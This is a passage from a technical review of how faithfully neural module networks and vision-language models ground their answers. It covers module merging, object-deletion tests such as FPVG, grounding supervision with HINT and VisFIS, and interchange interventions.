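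The third remedy hides the words a module is not supposed to attend to, because LXMERT's word vectors reflect the whole sentence, which makes it easy for steps to merge. In one example, find[llamas] marked no llamas. The sentence also contained "eating", so the module was presumably marking only llamas that were eating, and there were none. Subramanian and colleagues set the vectors of unattended words to zero, so that LXMERT had to compute a module's input from the remaining words. With this change, find[llamas] marked the llamas.

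Hiding the other words in the sentence from the find module raised average recall from 0.39 to 0.51 and lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29. This would be expected if find had been using those words to exclude objects. Accuracy also fell by 2.3 points, the largest drop from any change to the Graph-count network.

Hiding words and pretraining raised the overall F1 by 0.05 and 0.08 when used separately, but by 0.19 when used together, plausibly because each addresses a weakness of the other. Pretraining teaches the `find` module what dogs look like, but later training can still merge its function with that of `filter` as long as the whole sentence is available. Hiding the other words makes merging harder, but without pretraining, `find` must learn about dogs from true-or-false answers alone.

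Other researchers have since supervised more of the steps. *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) sometimes feeds a module the correct output of the previous step during training, doing so less often as training proceeds. It notes that correct outputs cannot be extracted for every type of module.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Detection-based Intermediate Supervision for Visual Question Answering*, object to labels based on intersection over union (IoU). A napkin on a table overlaps with the table and perhaps a laptop, so such labels can teach a network to attend to all three. An earlier system also labelled only one of several pillows as the correct output of select(pillow). Liu and colleagues instead run each program on GQA's annotated scenes and train a decoder to write out every correct box as text. Accuracy rose only from 60.83% to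 61.31%, while one measure of how consistently the network answers a question and its sub-questions rose from 71.47% to 73.11%. However, the decoder produces the boxes from the network's internal state, and the next step receives that state rather than the boxes.

### The same check on text

Subramanian and colleagues also tested Text-NMN, a module network for DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs that require operations such as counting and sorting. Here, find[touchdown] spreads attention weights over the words of a football report, and the weights add up to one. They annotated the correct passages for 215 questions and scored each module by

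I = −Σᵢ log(total weight on correct passage i)

Lower scores are better, but the lowest possible score is usually above zero. With two correct passages, a module scores lowest by putting half its weight on each, which gives 2 × ln 2 ≈ 1.39. With five, the minimum is about 8.05. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another on the same questions.

With correct programs for some of the training questions but no supervision of the modules, the overall score was 11.2 (lower is better). Supervising the modules that find numbers and dates improved it to 6.5, and the F1 of the answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The labels, which covered only about 5% of the questions, came from heuristics introduced in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019). They also helped modules that had no labels, such as `find`, which improved from 13.7 to 7.6.

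The choice of modules also affected the score. Subramanian and colleagues report that it deteriorated to 8.4, evidently from 6.5, without the modules that sort and compare. For example, if no module selects the longest touchdown, the find module has to do it. In a version without program supervision, removing a module that could answer directly from the paragraph improved the score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

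### How steps merge

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, traced one such merger in detail in a network that also answers DROP questions. For "How many yards was the shortest field goal?", the program should find all field goals and then select the shortest. After ordinary training, the find module returned only the shortest, so the answer was still correct even though the selection step had nothing left to do.

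The merger hurt performance on counting questions, which need the complete list. On a subset with only minimum, maximum and counting questions, the network's F1 was 82.1 for minimum and maximum questions and 36.2 for counting.

Gupta and colleagues corrected this without labelling any field goals. They paired questions that share a find step, such as one about the shortest field goal and one about the number of field goals, and added a loss for any difference between that step's two outputs. They also constructed questions like "What were the field goals?" and trained the network on them without giving it the answers. Counting F1 rose to 58.8, and the error score for module outputs fell from 110.4 to 25.9.

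Pairing only the maximum and counting questions with these constructed questions barely helped, leaving the error score at 99.2. The network satisfied the new loss by returning the longest field goal for the constructed questions too. A find step that makes the same mistake on both questions is still consistent, so the method needs questions that use the step in enough different ways for every shortcut to fail on at least one of them. Over the full range of questions, the error score fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5.

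Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, reviews a related case from image segmentation. The researchers could apply the network's final module, which draws the output, to any intermediate step to see what that step had marked. Most modules behaved as intended, but one had turned into a preprocessing step for the others. Berlot-Attwell also notes drawbacks to the two main remedies, since simplifying modules limits what they can learn and supervising them requires more annotation.

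### Whether correct modules generalize better

A find module that returns all dogs should work in any program, but one whose function has merged with those of neighboring modules should fail when those modules change. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 with three of their networks: Layer-count, Sum-count and the best combination. In the first test, they trained the networks on programs with at most seven modules and tested them on longer ones. In the second, the training programs had at most one filter and the test programs at least two. In the third, filter and with-relation occurred together only in the test programs. The more faithful networks did not generalize better, and Layer-count, which had an overall faithfulness score of 0.11, tended to do best.

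The test on DROP had the opposite result. The training questions involved maximums and "greater than", and the test questions involved minimums and "less than", with correct programs throughout. Supervising the modules raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. Merging explains why the effect is so large. If the step that finds numbers learns to return only the largest, the answers to training questions about maximums are still correct, but a later step that looks for the smallest number cannot find it.

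The supervised network also had more information about the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correct steps. Gupta and colleagues come closer to isolating it, because their method adds no labels for answers or steps. With correct programs, the method raised F1 from 42.1 to 54.7 on unfamiliar arithmetic questions and from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that select an extreme value after filtering, though both test sets were small.

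For images, the best evidence comes from rendered scenes. *CLOSURE* (2019) tests module networks on new combinations of the parts of CLEVR questions, and finds that they often do poorly even with the correct programs. Based on this result, Berlot-Attwell doubts that the modules perform the operations the programs specify. The inference is reasonable, since modules that each did their own job should still work when rearranged.

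Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, built a network that prevents much of the merging. It splits a question into nested phrases and computes a set of objects for each phrase from that phrase's words alone. Apart from a separately trained object detector, it learned only from answers, yet it reached 96.1% on CLOSURE, compared with 72.4% for MAC. Its object sets had an average F1 of 95.9% on CLEVR and 94.7% on CLOSURE. The F1 scores cover only phrases that any correct analysis must contain, and only the little over 80% of those that the network separated out.

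Bogin and colleagues then loosened the restrictions. When they gave each word a vector that reflected the whole question, accuracy stayed at about 99% on CLEVR but fell to an average of 87.5% on CLOSURE, with large differences between runs. When they removed the modules for intersection and union, the general-purpose visual module also performed those operations. Accuracy again hardly changed on CLEVR but fell to 91.8% on CLOSURE. A model can therefore merge steps without losing accuracy on familiar questions, and testing it on new combinations can reveal this.

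Correct steps are only one influence on generalization. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), using separate modules to process the image helped in every experiment except the one on CLOSURE. Even the best network on NLVR2 had an F1 of only 0.47, so its steps may have been too inaccurate to give it an advantage. Layer-count could also draw on more of what LXMERT had learned in pretraining, which may have mattered more on new programs than having sound modules.

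### What the score says about faithfulness

Subramanian and colleagues call their score a measure of faithfulness because they treat the program as the explanation and the modules' outputs as the behavior it describes. If the modules don't perform the operations they are named after, a reader can't reliably predict those outputs from the program. In this sense, the score tests whether the program is a faithful description.

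Comparing each module's output with human annotation tests whether the steps are correct, but not whether the network uses them to produce its answer, because the comparison includes neither the answer nor any intervention on a step. A network that marks every dog correctly but predicts the number of dogs from the question alone would get a perfect score.

Visual-NMN's architecture makes this failure unlikely. With Sum-count or Graph-count, the answer can't bypass the box probabilities because it is computed from them by simple or even fixed arithmetic. But the F1 score leaves out every probability below 0.5, while Sum-count adds them all. Suppose find gives 0.99 to each of two dogs in a photograph and 0.05 to each of the other 34 boxes. The F1 is perfect, but Sum-count returns 1.98 + 1.70 = 3.68, while someone who looked only at the selected boxes would expect a count of two.

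A low score can reflect weak detection as well as a misleading name, as with the safety pins. Subramanian and colleagues present their score as an example of the graded evaluation that Jacovi and Goldberg called for in the same year. However, the score relies on human-provided labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against.

More recent work on language and vision-language models tends to define faithfulness without reference to correct answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asks a model what it would answer with different inputs, such as no image, and then supplies those inputs. The model's claim counts as faithful if it matches what the model then does, even if that behavior is wrong. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests causal use by editing an intermediate result and checking whether the final decision changes accordingly.

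Gupta and colleagues kept the original score but drew a stronger conclusion from it, that their network's performance was "improving for the right reasons". The score's fall from 46.3 to 13.0 isn't enough to establish that, but their results on unfamiliar programs make it more credible, because better module outputs would hardly help there if the answers didn't depend on them.

The network by Bogin and colleagues shows why high step correctness isn't enough to establish faithfulness. Its final classifier receives a representation of the whole question as well as the features of the selected objects. The researchers acknowledge that the network can "fall back" on this flexible last stage when the object sets don't represent the reasoning. For example, "What is the most common shape?" requires grouping and counting that no phrase in the question describes.

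Bogin and colleagues also ran the prediction test from the Stack-NMN study, adding a control group. On CLOSURE, people who saw the object sets correctly predicted whether the network was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 58.1% for those who did not see them. On CLEVR, where the object sets were slightly more accurate, the figures were 62.5% and 61.4%. Bogin and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the kinds of errors the network made. On CLOSURE, people could see that it had split the question wrongly or chosen the wrong module, which happened often, whereas on CLEVR most errors arose inside the visual module.

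## Removing objects from the image to see whether the answer changes

Human annotation can show that a module marked the right objects, but not that the answer depended on them. A more direct test is to delete those objects from the network's input and ask the question again. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, based a metric, FPVG, on this test and applied it to several systems, including MAC and a module network. All of them scored low, and the module network did only slightly better than comparable networks without modules.

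### Three runs per question

The networks in this comparison receive a photograph as a list of detected boxes, each described by a vector. Deleting an object means leaving its vectors out. FPVG compares the answers when the network is given all the boxes, only the relevant ones, or only the irrelevant ones.

GQA's annotations identify the objects that each question refers to. A detected box is relevant if its intersection over union (IoU) with one of these objects exceeds 0.5, and irrelevant if it covers no more than a quarter of any of them. The detector that Reich and colleagues used for most networks produced an average of 91 boxes per image, of which 5 were relevant, 62 were irrelevant, and the rest were neither.

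A well-grounded answer should stay the same when only the relevant objects remain and change when only the irrelevant ones do:

FPVG = 1 if a_all = a_rel and a_all ≠ a_irrel, and 0 otherwise

Here a_all, a_rel and a_irrel are the answers in the three runs. A network's overall score is the percentage of questions that pass. Suppose a photograph shows a red truck parked beside a fruit stall:

| Question | All objects | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | FPVG |
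|---|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the truck? | red | red | gray | 1 |
| What color are the bananas? | yellow | yellow | yellow | 0 |

Both original answers are correct, but the network still answers "yellow" after the bananas are removed, so that question fails the test. It would also fail if the answer changed when only the bananas were kept, because something else in the image would have affected the original answer.

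The formula does not depend on whether the answers are correct. If the network called the truck "orange" whenever the truck was present and "gray" otherwise, the question would pass. Reich and colleagues allow this because a network can rely on the right object and still misrecognize it. In their results, MAC gave wrong answers to about a third of the questions it passed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for captions. If an object's name disappears from the caption when the image is disturbed, the model is sensitive to the image but may not have identified the object correctly.

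### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two conditions are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text in 2020. If p is the probability that the network assigns to its original answer in each run, then

sufficiency = p_all − p_rel

comprehensiveness = p_all − p_irrel

Good grounding means a low value for sufficiency, because the relevant objects alone preserve the answer, and a high value for comprehensiveness.

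Reich and colleagues combine sufficiency and comprehensiveness because each can mislead when averaged separately. A network that ignores the image gives its answer the same probability in all three runs, so it scores zero on both measures, which is very good for sufficiency but very bad for comprehensiveness. FPVG requires both conditions to hold for the same question.

They also object to using the probability of a single answer. Suppose "red" falls from 0.40 to 0.395 in the relevant-only run, while "blue" rises from 0.38 to 0.41. Sufficiency is nearly perfect at 0.005, but the answer has changed from "red" to "blue". FPVG avoids this problem by comparing the answers themselves, but it misses changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. If "red" falls from 0.95 to 0.50 when the truck is removed and remains the top answer, the question scores zero even though the truck clearly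 mattered.

To check FPVG, Reich and colleagues removed one object at a time from the input of UpDn, a widely used network that attends once to the detected objects and has no modules. They ranked the objects by how much each removal affected the original answer. For a question with N relevant objects, they counted how many of these were among the top N. On average, 29.8% of the relevant objects were in the top N for questions that passed FPVG, compared with 16.0% for those that failed. The difference is in the expected direction, but this check, like FPVG itself, relies on removing objects.

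### Results on GQA

MCAN and OSCAR+ are Transformers without modules. MMN is also based on a Transformer, but it follows a program from a separate parser. DFOL and VLR are neuro-symbolic systems that apply logical or retrieval operations to the detected objects. The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers that passed FPVG, calculated from the published figures.

| Network | Accuracy, all objects | Relevant only | Irrelevant only | FPVG | Correct answers that passed |
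|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2% | 58.1% | 44.3% | 22.6% | 26% |
| UpDn | 58.0% | 58.5% | 44.3% | 25.4% | 27% |
| MCAN | 65.8% | 67.3% | 44.6% | 26.4% | 31% |
| OSCAR+ (VinVL features) | 70.0% | 71.8% | 50.2% | 26.4% | 29% |
| MMN | 68.2% | 64.4% | 43.9% | 28.2% | 32% |
| DFOL | 57.5% | 57.4% | 36.7% | 30.2% | 35% |
| UpDn (VinVL features) | 64.8% | 68.3% | 43.0% | 33.2% | 37% |
| VLR | 57.4% | 61.3% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 43% |

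MAC had the lowest score, answering 44.3% of questions correctly with the relevant objects removed. This is close to the 42.1% that Hudson and Manning reported for a network given no image. MAC therefore seems to have gained little from the irrelevant objects, but guessing alone could account for much of its accuracy.

Only 26% of MAC's correct answers passed the test, and even VLR's pass rate was below half. For most correct answers, the test therefore provides no evidence that the network needed the objects in the question. If a network still answered "red" with the truck removed, an attention map highlighting the truck would be a poor explanation of that answer.

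### How much of the ranking modularity explains

MMN scored 2.8 points higher than UpDn and 1.8 higher than MCAN. Its modules may have contributed to this, but its training may have too, since it included an extra loss for correct grounding. MMN also trained first on GQA's full set of 14 million questions, while UpDn and MAC trained only on the balanced set of about a million. DFOL trained on the full set too, and it received the correct programs during testing because its published code included no program parser.

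Better image features made a larger difference than any of this. UpDn's score rose from 25.4% to 33.2%, well above MMN's, when it used features from another detector, VinVL. Reich and colleagues warn against comparing scores directly between detectors, because the relevant and irrelevant boxes differ and so do some of the questions. But OSCAR+ used the same VinVL features and scored only 26.4%, 6.8 points below UpDn. Neither network has modules, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between MAC and MMN.

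MMN's ranking also depends on the irrelevant-only run. In an appendix, Reich and colleagues dropped that run and counted only how often the answer stayed the same with the relevant objects. On GQA-101k, a smaller version of the dataset, VLR kept its answer 79.5% of the time, UpDn 77.6% and MAC 73.9%. MMN came last with 62.0%, so it changed 38% of its answers even though the input still included every object that GQA lists as relevant and the detector had found. This is surprising because MMN's program specifies the objects needed for the answer.

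Reich and colleagues take the new ranking as evidence against the shortened metric, partly because MMN and VLR were designed to encourage grounding. That reasoning is circular if FPVG is supposed to show whether such designs work. Their better argument is that a network that ignores the image entirely would get a perfect score on the shortened metric, which omits the irrelevant-only run. This makes the full metric preferable, but MMN's sensitivity to irrelevant objects still needs an explanation.

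VLR's lead is harder to attribute to features or training, because VLR uses the same detector as MAC and its inference has no trained parameters. It finds answers by applying fixed rules to a description of the scene, so it cannot learn to predict them from the question alone. The fixed rules probably matter more than the division into modules, since MMN's trained modules did not give it a similar advantage.

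### When the usual answers change

If guessing accounts for many correct answers, networks should do worse when the usual guesses stop working. GQA-101k tests this by redistributing questions so that the common answers to each question type differ between training and testing. MAC's accuracy fell from 52.1% on familiar data to 31.3% on the shifted data, UpDn's from 51.4% to 30.8%, and MMN's from 52.3% to 36.5%. VLR's stayed level, at 55.6% and 56.4%. FPVG hardly changed for any of the four networks. On the shifted data, MMN's FPVG was slightly lower than UpDn's (17.9% against 19.3%).

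Accuracy fell more on poorly grounded questions than on well-grounded ones when the data shifted. MAC's accuracy fell from about 59% on familiar data to 44% on shifted data for well-grounded questions, and from 54% to 31% for poorly grounded ones. MMN's fell from 66% to 55% for well-grounded questions and from 53% to 36% for poorly grounded ones. This fits the idea that many poorly grounded answers were lucky guesses, although the two groups may also contain different kinds of question.

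Across networks, grounding and accuracy were less closely connected. A follow-up by Reich and Schultz (2024), *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, suggests this is because models can still pass existing tests with shifted answers without grounding. On one such test, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, and two thirds of those correct answers were poorly grounded.

Reich and Schultz therefore built a test, GQA-AUG, that changes the image content but keeps the question. They chose questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat", and altered the relevant objects in the input so that the right answer became "dog", "bird" or another animal. Their networks receive each object as word vectors for its detected name and attributes, so these changes required no pixel editing.

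They also tried a remedy they call infusion. During training, it corrects the detector's output where relevant objects were missed or misnamed, without changing the questions or answers.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | FPVG, ordinary training | Accuracy, corrected inputs | FPVG, corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 15.8% | 21.6% | 63.9% | 64.5% |
| UpDn | 16.3% | 27.3% | 64.4% | 66.3% |
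| LXMERT | 13.8% | 18.9% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| MMN | 21.1% | 27.0% | 59.9% | 57.9% |

VLR, which has no trained inference to correct, reached 81.2% accuracy and an FPVG of 78.8%.

The size of the improvement suggests that the networks had learned to guess because their inputs were noisy. If a detector often mistakes cats for dogs, its description of an object is unreliable evidence for the answer, and habits learned from the question become more useful. With corrected inputs, MAC's FPVG score tripled with no change to its architecture. MMN also improved, but fell behind both MAC and UpDn.

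The training data had a far larger effect than modular design and removed MMN's advantage. This is stronger evidence than the original ranking was that modular design contributes little to visual grounding. However, it covers only questions about object names and inputs made of words, so networks that receive ordinary image features might respond differently.

### Training networks to rely on relevant regions

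Another approach is to train grounding directly, for example by making a network's attention maps match human ones. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Taking a HINT* and found that it did not reduce guessing, because the layers after the attention step could still produce an answer without using what the network had attended to.

Their method, HINT, instead supervises how strongly the answer responds to each region. It calculates the importance α of a region from the gradient of the correct answer's score, and compares the order of the regions with a human ranking. The loss is

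L = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ L_task

where the sum covers all pairs of regions that the network ranks in the wrong order, L_task is the usual loss on the answer, and λ sets its weight. With human attention maps for 6% of the training data, HINT raised UpDn's accuracy by 7 points, to 46.7%, on VQA-CP, a version of the VQA dataset with shifted answers.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the HINT training with deliberately bad guidance. UpDn's accuracy was 40.1% without HINT and 48.2% with human maps. It was 48.0% when the human relevance scores were inverted, so that the least relevant regions ranked highest, and 48.1% when the relevance scores were random. A simple penalty that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero, applied to 1% of the training data, raised accuracy to 48.9%.

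HINT's gain in accuracy does not show that the network learned to use the right regions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization. They argue that the extra loss disrupts what the network has learned about common answers, which helps when those answers are less common in testing. In VQA-CP, "no" is more frequent than "yes" in training and less frequent in testing. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 47.2% to 47.5% on questions that are neither yes/no nor about numbers. On the ordinary VQA dataset, where answers that are common in training are also common in testing, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%.

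Human maps improved grounding somewhat compared with the bad ones, but for 70% of HINT's correct answers, the region with the strongest influence was not among the three most relevant. HINT also had little effect on FPVG, raising UpDn's score from 25.4% to 26.0%.

VisFIS, a later method, passed the random-annotation control that HINT had failed. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) train the network to answer correctly from relevant objects alone and to be maximally uncertain when only irrelevant ones remain. Further loss terms reduce the influence of irrelevant objects and align the network's gradients with human importance scores. On shifted data from CLEVR-XAI, a version of CLEVR with masks of the relevant objects, this training raised UpDn's accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%. Training with random annotations instead lowered it to 33.3%, so the content of the annotations mattered.

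VisFIS also raised UpDn's FPVG score on GQA to 32.6%. Part of this gain may come from training the network on the same kinds of reduced input that FPVG uses. Ying and colleagues themselves advise caution about such metrics. Across many versions of UpDn, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding their measures of whether a network relies on the right objects did not improve the prediction of accuracy on shifted data (the correlation was 0.852).

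For single answers, an explanation's agreement with human annotation was a good guide to whether the answer was correct if the explanation was faithful, but almost no guide if it was unfaithful. Faithfulness was measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A heat map that resembles human annotation is therefore a sign of sound reasoning only if the network depends on the regions the map highlights.

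Errors in object detection may have hidden some of the benefit of these methods. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) reports that the input contained all the relevant content for only about a quarter of its GQA test questions. On questions with complete input from a shifted test set, VisFIS raised accuracy by 1.7 points when trained on ordinary inputs and by 6.3 points when trained on corrected ones. Attention supervision, which Selvaraju and colleagues had dismissed, raised accuracy by 3.6 points with corrected inputs.

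More precise guidance also helped more than rough guidance, which suggests that regularization was not the whole explanation. But the benefits did not carry over consistently to human-written questions from the VQA dataset.

### Objections to deletion tests

FPVG depends on the annotations listing every relevant object. Reich and colleagues give the example of a question about the color of a soccer player's jersey. GQA may list only one player as relevant when several teammates wear the same jersey. Deleting that player leaves the teammates among the irrelevant objects, and a network that gets the color from them fails the test even though that evidence is valid.

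Matching boxes to annotations adds more error, because a box can be in the right place and still have the wrong content. When Reich and Schultz also required a box's detected name and attributes to match, the average number of relevant boxes per training question fell from 5.4 to 2.6, and UpDn's FPVG score on the same test questions fell from 26.8% to 12.9%. The absolute values therefore mean little, and it is safest to compare networks tested with the same boxes and matching rule.

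Deleting objects also produces inputs unlike those in training. A network trained on about 90 boxes per image may change its answer because it receives only five, regardless of which five. Results with only the relevant objects suggest that this is a minor problem for UpDn and MCAN, whose accuracy rose slightly. MMN's accuracy fell by 3.9 points. MMN may depend on objects that GQA counts as irrelevant, or it may perform poorly when given few objects, and FPVG cannot distinguish between these explanations.

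A perfectly grounded network can also fail this test when a question has only two possible answers. For example, a network might answer "Is the truck red?" by checking the truck, and guess at random when the truck is missing. It would keep its original answer half the time, and so fail half of these questions. If it always answered "no" when it found no truck, it would fail every question whose original answer was "no".

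Question type affects FPVG scores. In one of the GQA splits from Reich and Schultz's follow-up, UpDn scored 24.3% overall and 30.9% on open questions, which implies about 17% on the remaining questions, which offer two possible answers. Some of the low scores in the original comparison therefore reflect the mix of questions as well as the networks.

The same problem can affect open questions. A network might answer "yellow" based on the color of the bananas in the image, then give the same answer after they are removed because bananas are usually yellow. FPVG counts the original answer as poorly grounded, even though it was based on the image. An unchanged answer shows that the network did not need the object, but the network may still have used it.

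Replacing the yellow bananas with green ones would distinguish the two cases. GQA-AUG makes this kind of change. Even though VLR follows fixed rules, its FPVG score rose from 47.2% on the original versions of the GQA-AUG questions to 78.8% on the altered ones. The rise may reflect better protection against coincidental guesses, but the altered inputs also contained fewer detection errors.

### Deletion tests on vision-language models in 2026

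Recent tests edit the picture because current vision-language models do not usually take a list of objects as input. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether an object was present in photographs that did contain it. They then blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often four of the models answered "yes".

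| Model | Original | Object's pixels black | Whole box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The first edit is a weak test because it leaves a black silhouette. If the outline is clearly a baseball glove, "yes" is a reasonable answer. Blacking out the whole box removes the outline, and the "yes" rates fall further. Replacement is the strongest test because the answer should always be "no", provided the photograph contains no second glove. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" in about a third of these cases.

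These models do use the image, since their accuracy on a balanced set of such questions fell to roughly chance without it. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models often rely more on the surrounding scene than on the object, for example by inferring a glove from a baseball field whether or not a glove is visible. The edits also lowered the models' preference for "yes" over "no" in many cases where the answer stayed the same, which a metric based only on final answers would not detect.

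A model that can answer in free text could point out that the object is missing. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) describes benchmarks that remove an object but keep its usual surroundings, then ask a question that presupposes the object. The correct answer is then that the object is missing, whereas FPVG's irrelevant-only run has no correct answer. Models may need training to answer this way, however. When Lan and colleagues offered "unknown" as a choice and supplied no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

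A model can give the same answer without the image for more than one reason. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) distinguish between models that answer from patterns in the text and models that construct false visual content internally and answer as if they had seen it. A deletion test gives the same result for both, but according to the paper, removing textual biases from the data would address only the first.

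Deletion can also test a system's own attention map instead of human annotations. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) masks the regions that its model attends to most. Accuracy on V\* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large images, falls from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowers it only to 77.7%. This shows that the map marks regions the model needs to answer correctly. The paper also concludes that the map is faithful, but the drop does not prove that the model used its map, because a separate object detector that found the right detail would pass the same test without having any part in the model's computation.

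### What happens between the image and the answer

FPVG has a similar limitation because it uses only the input and the final answer. A network can score high even if it merges the find and filter steps or counts dogs by a different method from the one in its trace, so a high score cannot show that the trace is faithful.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies a grounding test to the reasoning steps themselves, using object detectors and similar tools to check the claims in models' written reasoning about videos and navigation. Changing the visual input lowered the share of supported claims by 18.2 points, while paraphrasing the question lowered it by 3.1, even though accuracy fell by about 8 points in both cases.

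Models with more supported claims also kept more of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, with a correlation of 0.83. The 24 data points come from eight models, so they are not independent, and stronger models may simply do better on both measures. Rahman and colleagues found a similar correlation among five models of about the same size, so size is unlikely to explain it, but other differences in quality might.

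Removing objects from an image can reveal a reasoning step that does not fit the image, but it cannot show that the answer depends on that step, because the change may affect the written reasoning and the answer separately. To test that dependence, an experimenter has to change the step and keep the image the same.

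## Swapping intermediate results to see whether the answer follows

An experimenter can change a step's output without changing the image by using what *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, then repeats one run with a single internal result copied in from the other. The experimenter also makes the same swap in the stated program to get a predicted answer, and checks whether the network's answer matches it.

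Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. It answers 6 for (1, 2, 3) and 15 for (4, 5, 6). If a group of neurons holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying its values from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Copying the values of neurons that the network ignores would leave the answer at 6, and copying those of neurons that already hold the final answer would change it to 15.

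If the network and the program agree after every such swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. The program leaves out most of what the network does, but correctly predicts the effect of intervening on the parts it includes.

Geiger and colleagues also compared swaps with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal state. They studied BERT, a language model, as it decided how two sentences are logically related. Probes could recover the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. A network can therefore hold correct intermediate information in places where it doesn't use it.

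### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the program agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all ordered pairs of N inputs:

accuracy = (1 / N²) Σ [P(a ← b) = M(a ← b)]

Here P(a ← b) is the program's answer for input a with one intermediate result taken from input b, and M(a ← b) is the network's. The bracket is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. In practice, researchers sample the pairs.

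A network can answer every question correctly and still fall short on this measure. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. It computes two internal values and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1:

v₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

v₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

The network answers all four possible inputs correctly. According to the program, v₁ stands for x₁ and v₂ for x₂. Copying v₁ from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (0, 1) should therefore produce "true", because both values now stand for a 1. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, and the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so accuracy on the swaps is 81.25%. They fail because each value also carries a trace of the other input, and the network needs both traces to reach its threshold.

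The values 0.45 and 0.50 may never occur together in an ordinary run. This is a milder version of the problem with correcting concepts by hand, because the network does produce each value separately. A failed swap shows that the program mispredicts the network in that state, but not whether the network would ever reach that state without a swap.

### Moving a map of dogs between photographs

The same test works on a module network. Suppose photograph A shows three dogs, two on the left and one on the right, and photograph B shows one dog on the left. The question is "How many dogs are there?" and the program is count(find[dogs]). Each of the three imaginary networks below answers 3 for A and 1 for B. The experimenter then swaps the outputs of find[dogs] for the two photographs.

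| | B's map copied into the run on A | A's map copied into the run on B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Network that works as labelled | 1 | 3 |
| Network that ignores the map | 3 | 1 |
| Network whose map covers only the left half | 2 | 2 |

In the last network, the find module marks only the dogs on the left, and the count module itself detects any dogs on the right and adds them. When B's map is used in the run on A, the count module adds one dog from the map to one from A's right half. The answer responds to the swap, so the find step has a causal effect, but the map doesn't match its label. The find module in N2NMN that concentrated on one half of the image suggests that a trained network could split the work this way.

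The choice of pairs affects the score. If the four ordered pairs include each photograph with itself, the network that ignores its map gets 50%, because copying a photograph's own map back in changes nothing, as the program predicts. The same network gets 0% on swaps for which the program predicts a different answer, so Geiger and colleagues concentrated on such swaps in their BERT study.

A correct prediction of 1 is still fairly weak evidence, because 1 is also the ordinary answer for B. A find module that encoded the final count in its output would pass this test. A question that counts dogs and cats together is a stricter test. If A contains three dogs and one cat, and B contains one dog and four cats, the ordinary answers are 4 and 5. Copying only the find module's output for dogs from B into the run on A should give 2, which neither original run produces.

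Even if every swap gives the predicted answer, a person may still misread the map. This would happen if the find module marked one patch of grass for every dog and the count module added up the patches. Swaps test how the network uses a result, so human annotation is still needed to check whether the marks are on dogs.

However, swaps can expose merged steps. For the earlier photograph of two black dogs and a white one, the experimenter can add the white dog to find's output without drawing it in by hand, by copying the map from a run on "How many dogs are there?" into a run on "How many black dogs are there?" As before, an answer that rises from 2 to 3 shows that the steps are merged. According to the program, the answer should not change, so an experimenter who discarded all pairs with no expected change would miss the fault.

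### When the objects are in different places

Counting is a convenient example because some count modules need only the map. Most modules also return to the image. *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (2019) gives the formula for Stack-NMN's Answer module, as its appendix lists it:

y = W₁ᵀ(W₂ Σ(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W₃c)

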